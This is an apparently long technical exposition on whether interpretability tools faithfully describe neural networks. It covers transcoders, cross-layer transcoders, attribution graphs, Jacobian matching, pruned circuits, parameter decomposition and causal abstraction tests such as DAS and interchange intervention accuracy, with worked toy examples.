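Each entry of f is the activation of one SAE unit, and each unit is a candidate learned feature. W and b determine when each unit is active, and each column of D is the direction that one unit, when active, contributes to x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the activations. The penalty keeps few units active at once, even though an SAE may have many times more units than the layer has neurons.

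A circuit also has to explain how the contents of one layer produce those of the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that SAEs are awkward for this because an SAE unit before an MLP affects a unit after it through many neurons, so the effect changes from input to input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a unit for Polish surnames activates a later unit, but not whether English surnames do the same or whether the Polish unit has this effect in other sentences.

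A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. The direct contribution of one unit to a later one is then the first unit's activation, which depends on the input, times a fixed number computed from the direction the first unit writes and the direction the second reads. Transcoders did not seem less interpretable than SAEs. When Dunefsky and Chlenski's team inspected 50 random units of each kind without knowing which was which, they could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

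In a chain of transcoders, the same concept often reappears in layer after layer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each unit reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. One unit can then replace a chain of similar units, which shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

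Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE that rebuilds the activations from understandable directions validly describes what they contain, even if clumsily. A transcoder also implies that certain units caused the output, which can be false. An ordinary transcoder has limited room to be wrong about those causes because it has to match the network after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory matched after every operation would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more room to be wrong because its units can write to later layers without reading the layers in between.

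### Reading an attribution graph

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with their largest CLT, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so they build a corrected version for each prompt. It copies the attention patterns from the original run and adds to each layer whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. These additions guarantee that its output exactly matches the original's, so the match is no evidence that the two models work alike.

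An attribution graph is a map of the corrected version on that prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active units, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge's value is the activation of the earlier node times the fixed weight between them, so a unit with activation 2 contributes 1 through a weight of 0.5. The values of a unit's incoming edges add up to its total before the activation rule applies. The researchers then prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, and read it backwards from the output.

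In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to units that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to units that promote "DAG".

The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can omit the important step. For example, the model answers B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to a unit that is active on tokens following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

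Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing the original model's activity along units' directions. The influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first unit. Changes also had similar effects in the original and replacement models one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a short stretch of a graph is more trustworthy than a long path.

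### A unit that memorises what the network did not

To show that a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism, Olah started with a layer whose mechanism is known. It returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x = −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons.

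Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder gained a unit that is active on p and outputs p. Its contribution has the form p × ReLU(λ p·x − b), where p·x is the sum of the first three inputs. For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, then p·x is 3 when x = p, so the activation is 1 and the unit correctly outputs p.

But the layer doesn't treat p specially. The transcoder memorised p because this reduces activity from the three units that the ordinary mechanism uses on p to one. In Olah's experiments, the amount of memorisation depended on how often p appeared multiplied by how strongly training penalised activity.

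The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the second input rises to 1.1 and the ordinary units stay inactive. The layer outputs 1, 1.1 and 1 in the first three places, but the memorising unit's activation rises to 1.1, so the transcoder outputs 1.1 in all three.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The Jacobian is the table of slopes that records how each output responds to a small change in each input. At p, the layer's Jacobian for the first three inputs has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising unit's Jacobian has 1s in all nine entries.

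To fix this, Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a training penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians would take a lot of computation for a large model, but one can instead nudge the input in random directions and compare the responses. Averaged over many directions, this gives the same penalty up to a constant. In the toy example, Jacobian matching removed the memorising unit, though some of the ordinary units remained slightly off.

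Olah did not present this as a finished solution. The penalty can stay low if a transcoder uses units that have steep slopes but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable in a network with superposition. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian also contains small responses for the other things those neurons help to represent, and a readable explanation should probably omit those responses.

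More fundamentally, Jacobian matching cannot distinguish layers that compute the same function, such as Min-1 and Min-2, because their Jacobians are the same everywhere (the property behind implementation invariance). It detects the memorising unit only because that unit computes a different function near p.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that larger transcoders matched the original layer's Jacobian less well than smaller ones did. They point out that sparsity itself limits the match. A transcoder with 50 active units can respond in at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP may respond in many more.

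Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it replaces in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The similarity was about 0.3, compared with the 0.58 that the memorising unit would score at p. Nearly all of it came from transcoder units that each closely copied a single MLP neuron. Those units scored about 0.3 on their own, while the others together scored about 0.05.

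The units that were not copies of neurons were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points. At four of the five sizes they tried, most of the units that appeared in both transcoders were copies of neurons. Even with a million units, only about 22,000 appeared in both.

The remaining units may still be useful. Some detect specific two-word phrases that no neuron picks out, and the Jacobian test covers only small changes. But the result is a reason not to infer a mechanism from these units without further evidence. Another reason for caution is that the most active neurons alone, with a small trained correction, predicted the model's outputs better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed its activations worse. This suggests that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct has little effect on what the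 model does.

### Two steps become one lookup

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a failure specific to CLTs, using a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

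The researchers trained a CLT on all sixteen possible inputs. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed every activation perfectly using eight units in the first layer and none in the second. Four units each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four handled the cases where a pair matched.

For example, the hand-made unit ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) outputs 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other fifteen inputs. It can write 1 to e and g in the first layer and 1 to i in the second. Three similar units cover the other inputs for which the answer is true, and further units can supply the intermediate values for the remaining inputs. In a circuit traced through these units, the inputs would appear to determine the answer directly, with e, f, g and h as by-products. In the network, the inputs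 affect the answer only through those four neurons. Ordinary transcoders, trained one per layer and unable to write to later layers, recovered the two steps.

| Test | i in the network | i in the hand-made lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same input, with e, f, g and h erased after the first layer | 0 | 1 |
| Input 1.5, −1.5, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row covers all sixteen training inputs, on which the two always agree. The second row shows an intervention on the step that the lookup skips. In the third row, e is 2, which is enough to activate i by itself, but none of the four lookup units is active.

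### Why the penalty favours the lookup

The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* is based on each unit's activation times the length of all the vectors it writes, joined into one. If a unit with activation 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3. Nine separate units that each wrote one of those vectors would have a total length of 9. The penalty then passes each unit's figure through a function that levels off, which further reduces the added penalty for writing to more layers. Some other CLTs instead limit the number of active units, so writing to more layers doesn't count against a unit at all.

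Once a unit is active in an early layer, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can often keep the number of active units down by having that unit write to later layers too. This is legitimate where later layers merely repeat or strengthen the same concept, which is what CLTs are for. But training rewards it just as much where a later layer transforms an intermediate result into something new.

Penalizing active units separately for each layer would remove this advantage. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, however, that change made little difference to how active units were spread across layers, so the reduced penalty may not be the whole cause.

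The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found that the CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active units as later layers, while comparably trained ordinary transcoders were active fairly evenly across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the first two layers made nearly all the contributions to the output in CLT graphs, whereas contributions built up steadily in graphs from ordinary transcoders. Different groups produced the two sets of Gemma transcoders, so differences in training may explain part of that gap.

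The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The graph from ordinary transcoders combined units that promote words about selling with units that promote present-tense verbs. The verb units were active on 11 of 20 new prompts listing such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, and steering them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these units in the CLT, whose graph looked like plain memorisation. They accept that the CLT's account could be the correct one, though the steering result is hard to explain if the verb units correspond to nothing in the model.

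Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a milder case. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed units for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other through successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced the Copenhagen units to a few in the first layer, and the graph no longer showed this mutual activation.

Later work supports part of the explanation. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on Qwen3-8B that had 360 active units per token and could distribute them freely among 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8 units, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last received only 0.9 because units in earlier layers already reconstructed much of its output. But the sixteenth layer, which was among the hardest to reconstruct, received the most, at 14.4. So CLTs do shift computation to earlier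 layers, but they don't necessarily collapse a large model into its first two.

### Whether it matters if the predictions are right

Some readers of the double-XOR work questioned whether the skipped step was a problem. One argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it makes a circuit mispredict the network on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. An author agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on other data, but thought faithfulness required more than that. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, much as adders A and B reach the same sums by different steps.

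The reader's own standard is enough to rule out the hand-made lookup, which fails on the input 1.5, −1.5, 1, 1. In the multiplication example, no ordinary input could show that an account is wrong, so the objection is sound only if "new inputs" includes interventions inside the network.

### Pruned circuits that are readable and wrong

Another approach is to make the original network easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Pruning these models for simple tasks left circuits about a sixteenth the size of those from ordinary models with similar performance. Ablating the small circuits severely damaged performance, which the researchers took as evidence that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

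A 2026 replication also found small, readable circuits in most cases, but several of them misrepresented the model. One task was to choose "him" or "her" in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose correctly by matching the gender of the first name or by picking the opposite gender to the second.

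Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 produced circuits that scored well on this task. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender, as expected if they used the second strategy. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in these cases, so it cannot have relied on that strategy.

Pruning had also changed what some nodes did. One node activated negatively on female names in the pruned model but positively on male names in the full model. The circuit looked sensible because the researcher had read its activations after pruning. The replication also tested pruning on an arbitrary task, continuing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the real pronoun task needed only about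 10 nodes.

These circuits use the network's own weights, but the parts that pruning keeps may not work together the same way when the rest of the network is present. The replication set the activations of removed parts to zero, while the original work replaced them with averages, which may have produced more faithful but larger circuits. The results are stronger evidence against judging circuits by size and task performance alone than against training with sparse weights.

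### Splitting up the weights instead

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to avoid substituting different mechanisms for the network's own by decomposing its weights rather than imitating its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction in the activations and write another. Any selection of these pieces adds up to weights that the original architecture could have had. A second trained network estimates which pieces are needed for each input.

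Checking only that the supposedly needed pieces reproduce the output can miss other pieces that affect it. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing only the first lowers the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the supposedly unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. During training, they search adversarially for the combinations that change it most.

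This requirement also rules out a decomposition that merely memorises. Such a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training input, which gives the right output when it is the only piece present. Each explanation would be short and would reproduce the output perfectly, but it would be worthless. The decomposition would fail the requirement because leaving one input's piece in place while running another input would generally disrupt the second output.

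The researchers applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 205 of nearly 10,000 active pieces at each token. The pieces withstood a weak adversarial search moderately well. Their KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, but it rose to 40.2 after 320. For comparison, swapping 90% for 10% in the earlier example with "Mary" and "John" gave 1.76. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit faint noise in parts that barely matter, but they don't know how much is enough.

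### Influence is not a function

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph, which gives the function that each node applies to its inputs and can therefore be run to produce the output. Even with the right parts, an attribution graph shows only how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input, and the output can't be calculated from it without the original model.

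Suppose a node receives inputs u and v, both equal to 1, and computes either u × v or ReLU(u + v − 1). Both functions give 1, and the slope times the input is 1 for each of u and v, so the edges are identical. If u and v both rise to 2, the first function gives 4 and the second gives 3. The edges correctly show which inputs mattered but not how the node combined them, much as input attributions did for AND and OR.

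Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations of the model's behaviour incomplete because they count their own graphs as attribution graphs. A researcher can run a transcoder, since its weights give a function for each unit, but those functions make up the computational graph of the replacement, not the original network.

### Tests that catch a substitute mechanism

A replacement model with low reconstruction error that predicts the same next tokens as the original network can still have any of these failures. Stricter tests detect some of them, but none detects all of them.

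| Test | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs on inputs unlike the training data | Memorising units, lookups and pruned shortcuts | Different steps that compute the same function |
| Compare Jacobians layer by layer | Memorising units, and layers whose input the replacement ignores | Effects of large changes, and different ways to build the same layer |
| Erase an intermediate result in both models | Skipped steps | Steps that nobody thought to look for |
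| Compare a part's activations before and after pruning | Parts that changed roles | Parts that pruning wrongly removed |
| Remove many combinations of unneeded parts | Parts that cancel out, and parts invented for single inputs | Combinations that nobody tried |

A stricter check is to run a method on a language model whose parts are already known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. They then measured how closely an SAE and a transcoder recovered the directions that one layer's neurons write. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's direction and its best match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

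Imitating the layer's computation therefore recovered its real parts better than describing its output did, even though only imitation can get the mechanism wrong. The match was still well below 1, although the conditions were unusually favourable because the transcoder had as many units as the layer had neurons, with the same number active at a time.

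## Testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm

Researchers who trace circuits or train replacement models start with a network's parts and try to describe what those parts do. Another approach is to start with an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out, as in the swaps on adders A and B. In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations hold which variable, so researchers usually train a mapping to find them. But a flexible enough mapping can make almost any algorithm pass the test.

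### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, connected by two maps. The map τ converts the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and the map ω converts an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues say the two models match if

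τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. L is the network, H is the algorithm, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the intervention is in place. Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In adder A, τ reads the partial sum off neuron 1, and ω turns "set neuron 1 to 8" into "set the partial sum to 8".

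This equation alone lets τ mix activations from all over the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a perfect match of this kind doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups.

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on a sample:

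IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ N(b, s) = A(b, s) ]

D is a set of base inputs b paired with source inputs s. N(b, s) and A(b, s) are the outputs of the network and the algorithm after the swap, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. A perfect abstraction has an IIA of 1, but an imperfect one can also score 1 on a sample. Researchers often treat a high IIA as stronger evidence than it is. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for instance, takes a high IIA to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis.

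### Learning where a variable is

The two-neuron AND network passed its swaps only after a rotation of 20 degrees. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which comes from the same work, learns such a rotation by training. Let h be a layer's activations, and let R be a matrix whose k rows are directions of length 1, all at right angles. A swap along those directions changes the base activations to

h_new = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

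where h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source. Suppose there are two neurons, the base activations are (3, 1), the source activations are (1, 5), and the one direction is (0.6, 0.8). The base has a reading of 2.6 along that direction and the source has 4.6. The swap adds the difference of 2 along the direction, which gives (4.2, 2.6), and leaves everything at right angles to it alone.

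Researchers freeze the network and train R to make the outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm as often as possible. They then measure IIA on new pairs. Because the training targets are the algorithm's predictions, DAS searches for the mapping most favorable to the explanation.

### Add and double

Suppose a network doubles a number x and then adds 2. Its one hidden neuron holds h = 2x, and its output is h + 2. The proposed algorithm adds 1 and then doubles, so its intermediate variable is p = x + 1 and its output is 2p. The network and the algorithm both return 2x + 2.

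The network and the algorithm also give the same output after a swap. With 3 as the base and 5 as the source, h changes from 6 to 10 and the network's output changes from 8 to 12. In the algorithm, p changes from 4 to 6, and the output also changes from 8 to 12. The outputs match for every pair of inputs because p = h/2 + 1, so each intermediate value can be computed from the other. We therefore can't tell from an IIA of 100% which operation the network does first.

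Banning complicated mappings wouldn't help, since this one only rescales and shifts. Only a mapping fixed in advance distinguishes the two. If a researcher claims beforehand that the neuron's activation equals p, then setting the neuron to 10 should produce 20, but the network produces 12. An ordinary swap doesn't test this claim, because it copies the neuron's activation from another input without specifying what that number represents.

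These can be counted as two algorithms or as one with its variable relabelled. One reason to count them as one is that h and p are related like a temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius. Geiger and colleagues treat a reversible change of variables as a different way to carve up the same system, and any question about interventions on one set of variables has a counterpart for the other. But the operations differ, which matters to someone who edits them. For x = 3, deleting the network's last step gives 6, while deleting the algorithm's last step gives 4. The edit can be translated, since deleting "add 2" from the network amounts to subtracting 2 after the algorithm's doubling, but then deleting a step from the algorithm no longer predicts the effect of deleting a step from the network. It seems reasonable to count one algorithm if the explanation only has to predict the effects of changing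 values, and two if it also has to predict the effects of changing weights.

No relabelling turns adder B into adder A, because no mapping can recover the sum of the first two digits from adder B's neurons. Those neurons hold 1, 6 and 9 for both the input 1, 2, 4, 9 and the input 1, 3, 3, 9, but the first two digits sum to 3 in the first input and 4 in the second.

### When the mapping does the computing

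Large networks lose much less information about their inputs, which allows stranger relabellings. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm sets m₁ to 1 if the first pair matches, sets m₂ to 1 if the second pair matches, and answers yes if m₁ = m₂.

One of their circuits does not follow the algorithm. Unit d₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. Unit d₂ computes the final answer from all four objects at once, and the output copies d₂. Both of the algorithm's variables can still be recovered from this circuit with a mapping, because m₁ is d₁, and m₂ is 1 whenever d₁ and d₂ are equal.

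Suppose both pairs match, so that all of these values are 1. To swap in a first pair that doesn't match, an experimenter sets m₁ to 0, keeps m₂ at 1, and converts back to the circuit's own units. That gives d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 0, so the circuit outputs no, matching the algorithm. Every other swap also produces a matching output, even though the circuit doesn't use d₁. This is because the comparison of m₁ with m₂ happens in the conversion back, which is part of the experiment rather than the circuit.

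Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is no isolated trick. If the mapping can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that does the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
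3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gets the task right.

Adder B was safe because it breaks assumption 2, but transformers mostly aren't safe. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights satisfies the assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding in computer arithmetic.

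The proof relies on a single real number having enough digits to encode an entire input. The mapping converts each layer's activations into new coordinates, each of which encodes all of those activations, so each variable's value can be read from its own coordinate. A swap then combines coordinates from different inputs. If that combination never occurs on an ordinary run, the mapping can be defined to convert it back to activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. Assumption 3 guarantees that such activations exist, and because the inputs are countable, some of them are always unused.

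### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem shows that such a mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn one for Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task of choosing "Mary" after "John bought flowers for". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name belongs to the first or the second of the two people mentioned. They used a reversible neural network as the mapping instead of a rotation, and each swap replaced half of the dimensions in a middle layer.

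With this mapping, randomly initialised models of all four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, reached an IIA of 100%. These models couldn't do the task, so they don't even meet assumption 5, and they have no ability at the task for the algorithm to explain.

The test sentences were new, but they reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm, while the trained version still reached 100%. The mapping for the random model had apparently memorised facts about particular names. The result is less alarming in practice because a well-chosen test exposes the problem, but the usual precaution of testing on unseen sentences was not enough.

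Learned mappings can also fall short of the theorem's result. On the task with two pairs, one candidate algorithm stores the first object and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, because the activations seem to contain the first object.

### The case for linear mappings

DAS usually allows only rotations, which are linear, and this restriction affects the results. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA under a linear mapping rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. IIA was close to perfect throughout training under the most complex mapping, so it gave no information about what the model had learned.

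Linear mappings can also distinguish between algorithms that are logically equivalent. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to compute (a AND b) OR (b AND c), which is the same function as b AND (a OR c). Under linear mappings, the second formula had higher IIA, particularly in later layers, where the first formula's fell towards 50%. With a more complex mapping, both formulas scored almost perfectly.

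The way layers compute is also a reason to prefer linear mappings. A layer typically begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can use a linearly encoded variable directly. This is a reason to expect linear encodings to be common, but it doesn't show that all encodings are linear. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though they knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a variable it used this way.

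A low score under a linear mapping is therefore hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carry in arithmetic on four-digit numbers. On 64 held-out pairs, IIA was 1.6% for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. Perhaps neither version used a carry at that point, perhaps they encoded it non-linearly, or perhaps 1,024 training pairs were too few to find it.

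A high score can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear mappings combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the proposed variable. Suppose, for example, that the answer is V, which is 0 or 1, and that V reaches the output by a route that bypasses the layer under test. In that layer, activation a equals V but has no effect on the output. Activation b is 0 on every input, but increasing it by 1 would add 2 to the output.

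We can also swap along the direction halfway between a and b. If the base has V = 0 and the source has V = 1, the activations change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises from 0 to 1. If the values of V are reversed, the activations change from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Every swap passes, so IIA is 100% under a linear mapping, yet this layer never carries V to the output. Swapping a alone or b alone changes nothing, which is a useful warning sign. In a large model, though, a learned direction may mix hundreds of neurons, and it is less obvious how to split it into parts to test separately.

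### Which mappings count

Philosophers debated this problem decades before interpretability researchers did. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts as implementation, then ordinary objects implement many different programs. David Chalmers replied that a system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of the problem, because it applies even when requirements of that kind are imposed.

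They accept the conclusion. They say a network implements an algorithm if some reversible change of variables turns the network into something that the algorithm abstracts, and they are inclined to allow any such change. Even a contrived mapping lets an experimenter control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. If the circuit with the unused d₁ seems not to follow the obvious algorithm, they think that is a judgement about explanation, not implementation.

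For them, a good explanation has to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a child has solved the two-pair task with shapes and faces. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. The child only has to apply the existing judgement of "same" or "different" to the arrows. A contrived mapping gives no reason to expect success on new inputs, because it was built to fit the inputs already tested.

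Generalisation seems to be the right kind of standard, since it separated the trained and random Pythia models when the names changed. But a researcher then has to decide which new inputs are a fair test. Generalisation also doesn't settle the order of operations in the add-and-double network, because the relabelling works for every x. Geiger and colleagues also stress how hard Sutter and colleagues found it to learn the required mappings. That difficulty fits the algorithm that stores the first object, but not the 100% result on random language models.

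### Intermediates that are present but not passed on

A linear probe, an older and simpler test, is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict a quantity the researcher chooses. Researchers often report its success as R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A probe doesn't change anything inside the network, so on its own it can only support a claim that the quantity is present.

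Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, compared probes with interventions on a task that has a textbook algorithm. A transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to return that digit of N written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, B^D is 16, the quotient N/B^D is about 15.94, rounding down gives 15, and the remainder is also 15. The formula suggests an algorithm that computes the power, then divides, rounds down and takes the remainder.

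Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting points, with N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30. On combinations of N and B that the models had not seen in training, they averaged 99.83% accuracy. Linear probes then found every quantity in the formula:

| Quantity | Best R² from activations | R² from N, B and D themselves |
|---|---|---|
| B^D | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | 0.96 | 0.50 |
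| N / B^D, rounded down | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The right-hand column shows that the probes weren't just picking up simple correlations with the inputs. The locations also looked right, with the power clearest in the first layer at the token for D, the quotients two layers later at the same token, and the answer in the last layer at the output positions. A researcher could easily have stopped there and reported that the network follows the staged algorithm.

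One reason for doubt is that untrained copies of the networks already encoded the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree, in some cases nearly as well as the trained ones. Training still closed 98% of the gap between the untrained R² and a perfect score for the power in the first layer, but it never closed more than about a third of the gap for the quotients.

To find out what the outputs used, Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from attending to the token for D. Accuracy was 99.75% with the last six of the ten layers blocked, 91% with all but the first two blocked, and 35% with all but the first blocked. The outputs therefore relied mainly on information from this token in the early layers. But the quotients were already present at the token by then, so timing alone couldn't show which information the outputs were using.

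The decisive experiment replaced everything that the output positions read from the token for D, in every layer, with what they would have read on another input. The answer never changed when the other input had a different N or a different B. When it had a different D, the model gave the other input's answer 99.84% of the time.

This rules out the natural version of the staged algorithm, in which the token for D passes the power or the quotient to the output. In the example with N = 255, suppose the other input has N = 100. Its quotient is 6.25, so if the output relied on the quotient from this token, it should change from 15 to 6. If the other input instead has B = 10, its power is 10 instead of 16. If the output used this power with the original N and B, it would round 25.5 down to 25 and return a remainder of 9. The model still outputs 15 in both cases.

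The conclusion is also stronger because it doesn't depend on a choice of mapping. Darade and Thorat swapped the whole route rather than searching for a direction within it, and any encoding of the quotient would have to vary with N.

The experiment does not establish how the model gets the answer. In a search for a smaller circuit, Darade and Thorat kept about a fifth of the possible attention connections and retained 93.4% accuracy. N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes, and Darade and Thorat did not fully work out what happens after that. Once the model has collected all three inputs there, it could still compute the power and then the quotient, or it could use a method quite unlike the formula. Darade and Thorat have therefore refuted the staged algorithm only for the mapping that places its intermediates at the token for D, where the probes had found them.

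These activations encode N / B^D, but the network does not get its answer by passing that value on from this point. This is about as clear a case as anyone has found in a trained network of an explanation being true at one level and false at a neighbouring one.

### Explanations that hold for only some inputs

Most proposed algorithms pass some swaps and fail others. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be right for most inputs, or it might be wrong for all of them and often give the right answer by luck.

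In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by using different algorithms for different inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, then used DAS to search each layer for several possible intermediate values. The three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, and only the total remained by layer 11. Between those layers, no partial sum fitted all the inputs, though the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the sums of the other pairs.

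The method tests each candidate algorithm on swaps between all 1,000 possible inputs. It then assigns to each candidate a large group of inputs on which its IIA stays above a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It assigns the remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm that produces the total in one step, which always passes but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of an explanation as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial algorithm. A researcher can then choose explicitly between a stronger explanation and a more faithful one, a tradeoff that a single average would hide.

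They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. At a required IIA of 100%, single candidates covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of candidates covered 75% and another 88%. At a required IIA of 80%, every candidate covered all the inputs on its own, even though the candidates named different intermediate variables. An IIA of 80% on this task is therefore poor evidence for any one candidate.

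Some of the improvement from combining explanations could come from excluding failures, because the method uses the same swaps to form the groups and to score them, and it counts only swaps between inputs in the same group. A combined explanation would be more convincing if its groups followed a rule that someone could state beforehand, such as "when the first number is small", and the rule held on new inputs.

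### How certain a measured score is

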